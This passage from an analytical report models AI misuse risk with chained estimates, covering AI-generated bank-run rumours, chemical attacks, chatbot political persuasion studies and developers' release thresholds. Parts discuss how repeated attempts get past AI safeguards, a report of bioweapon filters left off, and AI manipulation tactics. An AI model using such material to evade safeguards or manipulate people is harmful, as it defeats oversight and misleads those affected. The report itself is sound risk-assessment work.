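In February 2025, the UK research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper estimated that £10 spent on social media advertising to spread AI-generated rumours could move up to £1 million of deposits, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). This is a short chained estimate, made by multiplying a few averages. It doesn't give an annual risk because it covers a single campaign and has no factor for how often anyone would run one.

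### From 1,000 adverts to £10.7 million

The researchers used AI to create false headlines, memes and websites that imitated real news outlets, all suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe. They showed samples to 500 UK residents. Afterwards 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27.2% somewhat likely.

From these answers the researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw money, Tech Monitor reports. The article doesn't explain the 405, which is well below the 608 in 1,000 who called themselves likely to act. Weights of 80% and 50% on the two groups would produce it:

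1,000 × (0.8 × 33.6% + 0.5 × 27.2%) ≈ 405

But taking two-thirds of all 608 would give the same number, so we can't tell from the number which method the researchers used. Either way, the discount is a judgement about how many people do what they tell a pollster they will do.

The average UK account balance in the study was £8,267, and 405 such balances come to about £3.3 million. The researchers put the total at £10.7 million once people share the rumour. Basic Thinking (2025), a German technology site, reports the survey answers behind that figure: 60% of respondents would tell one to three people, and 20% would tell more. If the first group told two people each and the second told five each, 1,000 people would pass the rumour to another 2,200. Applying the same 40.5% and £8,267 to all 3,200 people gives the same £10.7 million. This suggests that the researchers counted one round of sharing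 and assumed that people who heard the rumour from a friend would react like those who saw the advert.

The headline claim depends on the price of advertising. If nobody shares the advert, each person who sees it accounts for about £3,350 of deposits, so £10 has to reach about 300 people to move £1 million. That is £33 per 1,000 people, which is realistic. Fenimore Harper's *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation* describes a real scam campaign that spent up to £21,053 and reached up to 891,834 people, or roughly £24 per 1,000. Other accounts of the bank-run study are harder to reconcile with the headline claim. An online article, *AI misinformation could lead to mass bank withdrawals*, puts the cost of moving £150 million at $90 to $150, or £12 million to £21 million for every £10.

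### Would people who saw the advert move their money?

The 500 respondents looked at the rumours because someone had asked them to, but most people scroll past an advert. If only one person in 20 read the advert and took it in, the £3.3 million would fall to about £170,000. The poll can't show whether one in 20 is too high or too low.

The evidence is better on whether people believe such text once they read it. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The review found that people often rate false AI-written text as more credible than true information. Explaining beforehand how AI systems produce text and make errors lowered the credibility of false content by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

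Real campaigns may be less convincing than researchers' samples. In early 2026 a Google advert showed an anxious queue outside a branch of the Austrian bank Raiffeisen, with a caption about a fictitious cash crisis. The people in the picture were deformed and the sign read "Raifleisen", according to Krone's *Bizarre KI-Desinformation zielt auf Raiffeisen ab*. A Ukrainian disinformation analyst told the newspaper he suspected Russia of trying to stop the bank from leaving the Russian market. The article mentions no withdrawals. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) likewise found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger, but that the quality of their content remained low.

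A customer who believes a rumour about his bank may still not withdraw his money. Banking apps have made this easier, since he can move money in seconds, but he needs an account somewhere else, and he may check the news or ask his bank first. Someone answering a hypothetical question has no reason to make those checks. The researchers recommend that banks combine social media monitoring with withdrawal data to spot a run early. Banks could use the same records to measure how many customers withdrew money after a rumour spread.

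The chain also leaves out what would happen without AI. Press accounts of the poll mention no comparison group that saw a rumour written by a person, so the 40.5% can't be treated as the effect of AI. AI also doesn't change the main cost in the calculation, because an advert costs the same whoever wrote it. Anyone can write one false headline by hand in a few minutes. AI probably helps more with volume (the researchers generated 1,000 tweets in under a minute), but the £10 estimate doesn't account for that.

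### Whose money moves, and who loses it?

A few rich customers raise the average balance well above what a typical customer holds. The average still gives the correct total if the people who move their money have the same average balance as everyone else, but they may well not. In research published by the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), young adults were 30% to 40% more likely to run than middle-aged depositors, and people over 60 were about 30% less likely. Young people usually have less in the bank. Suppose half of a bank's customers are young, with £2,000 each, and half are older, with £14,000 each. If 50% of the young and 30% of the old withdraw everything, the bank pays out £2,600 per customer. Multiplying the average balance by the average withdrawal rate gives £3,200, which is 23% too high.

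The error would go the other way if people with very large balances were the most nervous. They have more reason to be, because deposit insurance covers each customer only up to a limit. In the UK that limit was £85,000 when the study appeared, so someone with £8,267 would have got all of it back if the bank had failed. But according to IADI, depositors who don't know they are protected behave as if they weren't.

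The amount of deposits moved is also a poor measure of harm. A scam victim loses the money they send, but a depositor who moves £8,267 to another bank still has £8,267, and the banking system as a whole holds as much as before. If the adverts reach customers of several banks, some of the flows cancel out. Losses begin when a bank has to sell assets cheaply to pay its customers, or when it fails. A large bank would have little trouble paying out £3.3 million, so the harm from this campaign could easily be close to zero.

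### Why averages fail near a tipping point

In the study's formula, twice as many adverts move twice as much money. A run doesn't grow in proportion to the adverts, because withdrawals lead to more withdrawals. A customer who hears that others are leaving has a reason to follow them even if he thinks the rumour is false, since the bank may run out of cash before he gets his money.

Suppose each pound withdrawn prompts *r* more pounds of withdrawals, each of which prompts *r* more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to:

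Total withdrawals = initial withdrawals / (1 − *r*)

Starting from £3.3 million, the totals are:

| Further withdrawals per pound (*r*) | Total withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 0 | £3.3 million |
| 0.5 | £6.6 million |
| 0.9 | £33 million |
| 0.99 | £330 million |
| 1 or more | no limit until customers run out of deposits or someone intervenes |

Raising *r* by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the total ten times larger. No survey could measure *r* that precisely.

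Using the average value of *r* can also be badly misleading. Suppose a bank can pay out £2 billion at short notice, and *r* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.1. The average is 0.8, which gives total withdrawals of £16.5 million, an amount the bank can easily pay. But if *r* is 1.1, withdrawals keep growing until they pass £2 billion, unless something stops them. Expected withdrawals are therefore at least £1 billion, about 60 times the figure from the average. Monte Carlo simulation would show this if the model included *r*, but not if it were run on the original chain, which only multiplies its terms and so has no tipping point.

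If everyone who heard the rumour passed it on to 2.2 new people, as the poll's answers suggest, 1,000 adverts would reach more than 50 million people after 13 rounds, nearly the whole adult population of the UK. Ordinary adverts don't spread like that, so people must share much less than they told the pollsters, or sharing must fade quickly. Counting only one round of sharing avoids this result, but nothing in the poll justifies stopping there.

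During a run, *r* can also fall if a central bank lends to a sound bank that is short of cash, a government promises to protect every deposit, or the bank itself reassures its customers. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a study in *Management Science*, tested such reassurances on a language model playing depositors of different ages and backgrounds who had just seen a viral panic post. Direct, personal messages with strong reassurances substantially reduced the simulated depositors' intention to withdraw. In IADI's research, trust in the competence of banks cut the odds of a person joining a run by about 46%, and trust in the government's competence cut them by about 37%.

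So the same £10 of adverts could achieve nothing at a healthy bank but bring down one already close to failing, and an attacker can wait until a bank is that weak.

### What Silicon Valley Bank can and can't show

Silicon Valley Bank was already in trouble when its customers withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in March 2023. By the study's formula, moving that much money would cost about £340,000 in advertising. But the actual run began after the bank truthfully announced a large loss on its bonds. Most of its deposits were above the US insurance limit, and many of its customers were technology companies and investors who talked to one another. The US government then guaranteed all the deposits to stop the panic from spreading. The case shows how fast a run can go when people can bank by phone, but it is much weaker evidence of what a false rumour would do to a sound bank whose customers are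 nearly all insured.

One case also can't set a base rate. If we count it as the only run of its kind in 15 years, the simplest estimate is one every 15 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one in about 590 years to one in less than three. That interval also assumes that the underlying rate stayed constant while phones and social media changed how people bank. We could add First Republic Bank, which failed a few weeks later. Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper say that online manipulation accelerated its fall. Including it would double the count but add little information, because both failures were part of the same panic.

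AI may not have triggered any bank runs yet. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the study as a hazard because no run had taken place. If none has occurred in the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release, the upper end of the 95% interval for the annual rate is about 0.75 runs, which rules out almost nothing. Data on failed attempts would be more informative, but banks have good reason not to publicise rumours they have just survived.

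### What stress tests could add

Official warnings about AI-driven bank runs describe what could happen, which an analyst can't turn into a probability. For example, Cyprus Mail reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that people could use generative AI to spread false stories and set off bank runs or other sudden crises.

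In January 2026 a committee of UK lawmakers urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told them that such a test would be valuable (Claims Journal, *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, 2026). The lawmakers also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor Breeden (2026) denied this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

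A stress test starts by assuming a shock and then works out which banks would survive it. It can't show how likely the shock is, but it could show how large an outflow each bank can withstand, which is what the bank-run study lacks. The lawmakers mainly had in mind market shocks that automated systems trigger, so regulators would need to write a separate scenario for a viral rumour. With those results, an analyst could build a different chain:

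Expected annual loss = campaigns per year × P(withdrawals pass the tipping point) × P(nobody stops the run) × loss if the bank fails

Past bank failures provide reasonable data for the last factor. The evidence for the first is little more than isolated cases like the Austrian advert, and the third depends on what a government would decide over a weekend. For the second, *Bank Run, Interrupted* offers a starting point. It feeds simulated depositors' answers into a contagion model, in which withdrawals spread from person to person through a network. This captures feedback that multiplying the factors together would miss. But the answers are only stated intentions, and the modeller has to choose how strongly one person's withdrawal affects the next person's. That choice largely determines whether the model produces a run.

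An analyst should also calculate this chain separately for banks in different conditions. At a bank that is about to fail, true news may start a run without AI, so AI can add little risk. At a very strong bank, even a convincing rumour would probably not cause a run. AI is likely to add the most risk at banks in between, where a rumour could start a run that would not otherwise happen. Supervisors may know which banks these are, but publishing the list could start a run.

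## Does the method work for chemical weapons and political manipulation?

SaferAI expects its six-step method to extend to chemical weapons and harmful manipulation, because both involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Murray and colleagues add that this still needs testing. A chemical attack clearly has all three features, but there are few cases from which to estimate the numbers. Researchers have run large experiments on several steps of political manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure the harm.

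### A chain for chemical attacks

The outline is the same as for other kinds of misuse:

Expected deaths per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × deaths per successful attack

Chemical weapons differ from epidemics mainly in the last factor. A virus can spread to people far from the release site, whereas a chemical weapon harms only those exposed to it. The model therefore needs no term for escalation, and the range of possible death tolls is narrower.

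Expected deaths are easier to estimate when death tolls vary less. Suppose the median chemical attack kills 10 people, and 90% of attacks kill between 1 and 100. If the death tolls are lognormal, the mean is about 27. If the range instead extended a factor of 100 either side of the median, which is conceivable for a released virus, the mean would be 50 times the median and would depend almost entirely on disasters that nobody has seen.

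Large errors are also easier to catch for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because a high annual death toll would usually require many attacks, and people would notice them. If a model's estimate of two fatal chemical attacks a year were correct, there would be only a 2% chance of seeing none in two years. In biology, one epidemic could cause centuries' worth of expected deaths, so a long period without one proves little.

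In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one class. He calls them linear, meaning that they lead to harm without feedback loops, and suggests traditional risk management techniques for linear risks. The linear label fits a chemical attack better than an epidemic, in which each infection can cause further infections, but his worked example is biological.

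There is little evidence on how much AI would help with chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of what AI systems know about hazardous chemistry and whether they refuse to share it. Like the written tests in biology, it measures knowledge, not success in a laboratory. A trial like the one with 153 novices in biology could show how the two are related, but no one seems to have published one for chemistry.

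### How much weight can Aum Shinrikyo bear?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, attacked the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon it had made. The attacks killed about 20 people and injured many more.

Aum may be the only group since 1970 that has made a chemical weapon and killed several people with it outside a war zone. One group in 56 years gives a rate of 1.8% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 10%. If we start counting after the Tokyo attack, there are no cases in 31 years, and the upper limit is again about 10%. Including Aum therefore hardly changes the upper limit, but it makes a rate very close to zero implausible. If such groups appeared once every 10,000 years on average, the chance of seeing one since 1970 would be about 1 in 180.

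The number of groups depends on whether war zones are included. Including them would at least double it, because Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, but Islamic State controlled territory, which few groups do. Aum's two attacks should not be counted as independent cases, since the same people carried them out with the same skills. Estimating actors and attempts separately, as the chain does, avoids this mistake.

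Aum is weaker evidence for the other factors. The two death tolls give some idea of how many people a typical attack would kill, but not how many the worst one would. Aum had thousands of members, plenty of money and trained scientists, so its record is weak evidence about small groups without those advantages. AI might help such groups most, but an analyst can't assume so, because in SaferAI's cyber models AI did not consistently help less capable attackers more than capable ones.

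### A chain for political manipulation

For political manipulation, the chain could be:

Harm = people reached × share persuaded × persistence × effect on behaviour × harm per changed action

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, come closest to supplying what the method needs for political manipulation. In one of their experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a US immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, support was still about 5 points higher. A video of a human advocate had about the same effect.

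They also tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot at all. They showed 8,253 Meta users an advert offering $1 for a conversation, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues then scaled this up to half of all American adults:

| Link | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the advert | 130 million | 130 million people |
| Share who hold a conversation | 0.9% | 1.15 million people |
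| Share persuaded | 13% | 150,000 people |
| Persistence after five weeks | 38% | 57,000 people |
| Effect on behaviour | assumed to be 100% | 57,000 votes |
| Harm per vote | no estimate | no estimate |

The assumption about behaviour is a strong one, because it treats everyone who comes to support the policy as a vote gained.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a vote costs $48 to $74 to win by chatbot and $100 by video advert. This comparison depends on how well the results carry over to real life. The researchers asked 12 experts what share of the video's effect would remain outside a survey, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% for video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At the median of 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7. If the chatbot also kept 14% of its effect, its cost per vote would be $340 to $530.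 People who choose to talk to a chatbot may be more attentive than people waiting for an advert to end, but nobody has measured how much difference that makes.

### What the persuasion experiments measure

The systems that Chen and colleagues tested are now old. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a non-political topic.

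| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These results are indirect evidence about the share of people persuaded, because an average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The 48% figure is closer to what should go into the chain, though an analyst would also have to subtract those who would have switched anyway.

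AI's uplift also depends on the medium. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the coached debaters' message length and writing speed, the systems' lead over the debaters disappeared. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12, so AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. In a medium that allows only short messages, AI might persuade no better than a skilled person. It could still hold far more conversations, but that gain counts toward the number of people reached rather than uplift.

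In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again to see whether the effects had lasted. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The ratio of AI's effect to the human persuaders' appears to have grown from 1.8 to almost 5, but the later ratio means very little because its denominator is so close to zero.

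About a seventh of AI's effect persisted. Using that figure in the table instead of 38% would reduce the 57,000 votes to about 21,000. But a campaign can contact people the day before they vote, so that most of the effect would remain when they do. Persistence therefore depends on when the conversations take place, which an analyst has to specify.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about another topic, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

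*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion, but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they can't rule out a moderate correlation between changing opinions and winning signatures.

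A more serious problem for the chain is that the two effects occurred mainly in different people. Opinions changed most among those who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased most among those who did. Multiplying the share persuaded by an effect on behaviour misses the supporters whom AI moves to act. The chain needs a second route:

Changed actions = people reached × (share persuaded × share of them who act + share already in favour × rise in their chance of acting)

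Suppose a campaign reaches 1,000 people and persuades 10% of them, and 20% of those persuaded act. That gives 20 actions. If the campaign also raises the chance of acting by 15 percentage points among another 400 people who were already in favour, it adds 60 actions, so the original chain would leave out three-quarters of the effect.

People also give up very little when they sign a petition or donate part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to more consequential behaviour, or to people who aren't paid to take part.

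### Rival campaigns

Fraudsters don't usually have opponents who put money back into their victims' accounts, but political campaigns do have opponents who try to win voters back. The net effect is therefore a difference between two chains:

Net votes = votes won by side A − votes won by side B

Suppose A wins 57,000 votes and B wins 55,000, a net gain of 2,000 for A. If each figure has a 90% range of 20% either way and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the difference runs from about −14,000 to 18,000, so we can't tell which side benefits even though both estimates are fairly good.

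A shared error matters less here than in a single chain, since overestimating how persuasive AI is would inflate both totals. Differences between the campaigns, such as one side's access to a better system, matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that companies could favour one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. Even if the net effect is zero, both campaigns may have done harm by misleading people.

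### No agreed unit of harm

In the cyber models, harm is a sum of money. For a political campaign, the most obvious unit is votes, but a changed vote isn't necessarily harmful. Ordinary campaigns exist to change votes, and AI could leave some voters better informed. To count a changed vote as harm, an analyst has to judge either how the campaign won it or whether the election result was bad, and the winner's supporters won't think it was. The same 20,000 votes might also decide a close election but make no difference in another.

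The harm from lost trust is no easier to measure. A survey can show that trust in elections fell by two points, but there is no accepted way to convert that into deaths or dollars, and the distrust may be justified if officials have been dishonest. Unrest has measurable consequences, such as injuries and property damage. However, a riot has many causes and can grow once enough people join, so multiplying averages may give a wrong estimate, as it does for a bank run.

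Researchers don't agree on whether an attempt at manipulation must succeed to count as harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish *process harm*, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is against that person's interests. Suppose an AI system uses manipulative tactics in a million conversations, changes behaviour in 5% of them, and half of those changes hurt the person. It has then caused a million process harms but 25,000 outcome harms. A count of one can't replace a count of the other, because in nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success.

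It would be unethical to cause participants serious harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Experiments can't fully show whether manipulation would meet that threshold, so an analyst has to use judgement.

The probability also depends on what counts as one event, a point that *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes about AI harms in general. If one conversation in a million causes serious harm, the risk per conversation is tiny, but a year with ten million conversations will almost certainly include at least one such case.

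Some researchers rate harm without a common unit. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) uses a set of questions to judge whether false content could have substantive consequences, what type they might be and, in some cases, how severe and lasting. The ratings can help fact-checkers decide what to look at first, but an analyst can't multiply them by the number of people reached.

The method looks more workable for narrow scenarios. If someone spreads a false polling date, the harm could be measured as the number of people who miss the vote as a result. Analysts could agree on that unit whichever party they support, and could check some of the estimates against turnout records.

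### SaferAI's claim and the published evidence

As of October 2026, nobody, including SaferAI, appears to have published a model this year that quantifies a complete chain for either chemical weapons or political manipulation. Chen and colleagues' 2025 estimate for manipulation covers effects only as far as votes. Liu and colleagues measure how far AI systems can shift opinions, including those of other AI systems, which is again a capability rather than an amount of harm.

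SaferAI's claim is therefore plausible but untested for chemical weapons. The chain of steps fits, and the main obstacle is the lack of good numbers for the actors and for AI's effect on their success. For manipulation, better numbers wouldn't be enough, because the claim depends on a measurable harm that researchers have yet to define. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms. A gradual loss of trust in elections seems to be one, so this limit may exclude much of what people fear from political manipulation.

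## Can these estimates decide whether an AI system is released?

A chained estimate can determine whether a system is released only if someone has first set a limit on tolerable harm. The leading AI developers don't seem to have published a numerical limit. They mostly base release decisions on what a system can do, and describe the remaining risk in words.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

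Developers already test AI systems against capability thresholds, which limit what a system can do. A risk threshold limits the expected harm from a system, for example to 1,000 extra deaths a year, so a company can apply one only if it has an estimate of that harm.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows a capability threshold in use. In September 2026 the company announced that Astra was its first system to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, regardless of how much damage it expected attackers to do.

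A risk model can help to set a capability threshold. If *B* is the baseline risk and *M* is the most extra harm per year that a company would accept, then:

Largest acceptable uplift = 1 + *M* / *B*

Uplift here applies to the whole chain, not to one step. If a company would accept 2,000 extra expected deaths a year, then with Righetti's baseline of 2,000, AI could double the risk before reaching the limit. But his 90% interval for the baseline runs from 146 to 35,000. With a baseline of 146, AI could multiply the risk by almost 15, while with 35,000 it could raise the risk by only 6%. The same limit could therefore justify a very lax capability threshold or a very strict one, depending on the baseline.

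Anterola and colleagues want their risk modelling to inform where companies set capability thresholds, and they state that their calculation does not determine release decisions.

### Does Righetti's scenario reach "severe harm"?

In its one direct comparison with a company's limit, GovAI's report concludes that an AI system past Righetti's laboratory and planning thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which the report gives as $100 billion. Righetti multiplied 12,000 extra expected deaths a year by $8.75 million, a value of a life that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency uses in cost-benefit analysis, to get $105 billion.

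OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Since 12,000 deaths meet the first criterion, there was no need to convert them to dollars. The resulting total of $105 billion also falls short of "hundreds of billions", and the value of a statistical life isn't economic damage in the usual sense. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but does not appear to have published a replacement.

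A bigger problem is that 12,000 is an expected value, whereas the framework describes severe harm as an outcome. For example, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm, "once realized", would be felt immediately or could not feasibly be remedied. In Righetti's scenario, nobody dies in almost all years, but when an epidemic does happen, it kills 2.5 million people on average.

If OpenAI's definition counted expected deaths, the risk without AI would already meet it, at 2,000 deaths a year. If only outcomes count, every epidemic in Righetti's scenario meets it, because the scenario includes only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, and no chained estimate is needed to show that. In the scenario, AI raises the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, but OpenAI's definition doesn't include a tolerable probability.

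A limit on single events must set both the size of the event and how often it may happen. A limit on expected annual harm needs only one number, but it covers different risks. AI-aided fraud could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year without any single scam taking a billion, so only a limit on expected annual harm would count it. Anterola and colleagues had a similar problem in cybersecurity, where they estimated annual damage but a legal limit applied to property damage from one incident.

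Righetti offers his estimate as only one input to decisions. He concludes that a system past both thresholds would probably need some targeted safeguards. That seems reasonable, but it depends on judging that an extra 0.85 percentage points a year is too much, not on the $100 billion.

### Which figure should stay below the limit?

Even when a limit specifies both the size and the probability of harm, a regulator must still choose which figure from a wide estimate to compare with it. Suppose the regulator would tolerate at most a 2% annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor. Righetti's median with AI is 1.0%, which is within the limit, but his 90% range goes up to 13%. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is about 2.5%, which is over the limit, and there is about a 30% chance that the true figure exceeds 2%.

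A regulator who wants to limit expected harm would naturally use the mean. A more cautious regulator might require the 95th percentile to stay below 2%, so the estimate would have to fall to less than a sixth of its current value. That rule would also give companies a reason to look for confident experts, whose narrower ranges would make it easier to pass.

### How developers link uplift to acceptable risk

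When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the system would help people with a basic science background develop weapons. Under this rule, a developer must show that uplift is small before releasing a system without them, so uncertainty leads to more protection. The rule doesn't require a chained estimate, but it also doesn't determine how good the safeguards have to be.

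Anthropic relies on an overall judgement to decide whether to release an AI system. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, after safeguards, as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new types as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concludes that its development and release of AI systems pass "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and continued work lets it do things that benefit society. The summary of the findings does not quantify the risks or the benefits.

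Anthropic also uses "marginal" differently from SaferAI, to mean the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Suppose three companies offer equally capable systems, which together cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. If one company withdrew its system, attackers would use the other two, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero. Anthropic therefore also assesses how high the risk would be if every developer had similar systems and practices. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses another baseline, the tools available in 2021. An estimate made against one of these baselines can't be compared with a limit set against another.

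Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to a risk threshold. Its threshold for cyberattacks, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, is uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". A chained estimate produces this quantity, but the quoted wording gives no figure for it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a system could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy in February 2026.

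### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable systems, it requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the result in numbers, bands or words, so a chained estimate would satisfy this requirement but isn't necessary.

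OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarises how the company follows the Code. OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its method for harmful manipulation is still at an early stage, and for many manipulation risks it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't release the system without further measures. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the system with tiers that mostly describe capabilities, adds a safety margin and makes an overall judgement. It sets no numerical limit, so an outsider with a chained estimate couldn't tell whether the system would pass.

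The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition covers the risk that a system will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. A chain built for one definition may leave out most of the harms that count under the other. Righetti's model, for example, excludes every attack that kills between 50 and 10,000 people.

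Small differences in wording matter too. Neither of Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attacks killed 50 people. But California's law, which the document is also meant to satisfy, counts serious injuries as well as deaths, according to Anterola and colleagues. Under that definition, an attack like the one in Tokyo could qualify.

### How safeguards change the result

Righetti's headline figures assume no safeguards, but a company decides whether to release a system with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for misuse has to show how many would-be attackers could still get help despite the safeguards, and a chained estimate can turn that number into a level of risk.

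Safeguards can remove the uplift from AI but not the baseline risk. The table applies two possible sets of safeguards to the point values from Righetti's model. The calculation assumes that people who get no help from AI are as likely to attempt an attack and to succeed as they would be if AI were unavailable.

| Safeguards | Annual chance of an epidemic | Amount added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14% | 0.98 points |
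| Stop 90% of attackers in every group from getting help | 0.26% | 0.10 points |
| Stop everyone except people with biology doctorates | 0.28% | 0.12 points |
| Stop everyone | 0.16% | none |

An analyst who cut the whole 1.14% by 90% would get 0.11%, which is less than the risk without AI. The 90% is roughly the reduction that experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected from combined company and government measures.

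The row for biology doctorates matters because companies exempt some users from their filters for legitimate work, and Anthropic vets these users individually. If only people with doctorates could still get help, better filters would not lower the risk further, but better vetting might.

Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the harm from AI by a single number. It is 1 for a system that the public can use through the company's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a system that anyone can download, because users can then remove the safeguards. This is simple, but a single number can't represent safeguards that stop novices but not experts. These values are placeholders too, and Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest for this part of the model.

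A figure like 90% has to come from tests in which skilled people try to get past the safeguards. Testing single requests isn't enough, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance. Halving the success rate of each attempt would lower this to 39%. Monitoring would help more in this example. If the success rate stayed at 1% but the company detected 5% of failed attempts and permanently banned the attacker when it did, his overall chance would be at most 17%, however many times he was willing to try.

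OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit harm. As with Fouchier's laboratory precautions, the layers' failure rates can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each stop 90% of attackers would let 1% through if they failed independently, but 10% if the same trick defeated both.

Risk estimates that count on safeguards also depend on those safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The number of chats doesn't show how much risk this added, which depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. But any safety case that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong for those eleven months.

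Chained estimates can help set a target for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's misuse safeguards. If a company decided that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, its safeguards would have to stop about 90% of attackers on Righetti's figures, or 95% if the uplift were twice as large. The target would be only as reliable as the estimates behind it, but testers would know what level of protection they had to demonstrate.

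### Words, bands or numbers?

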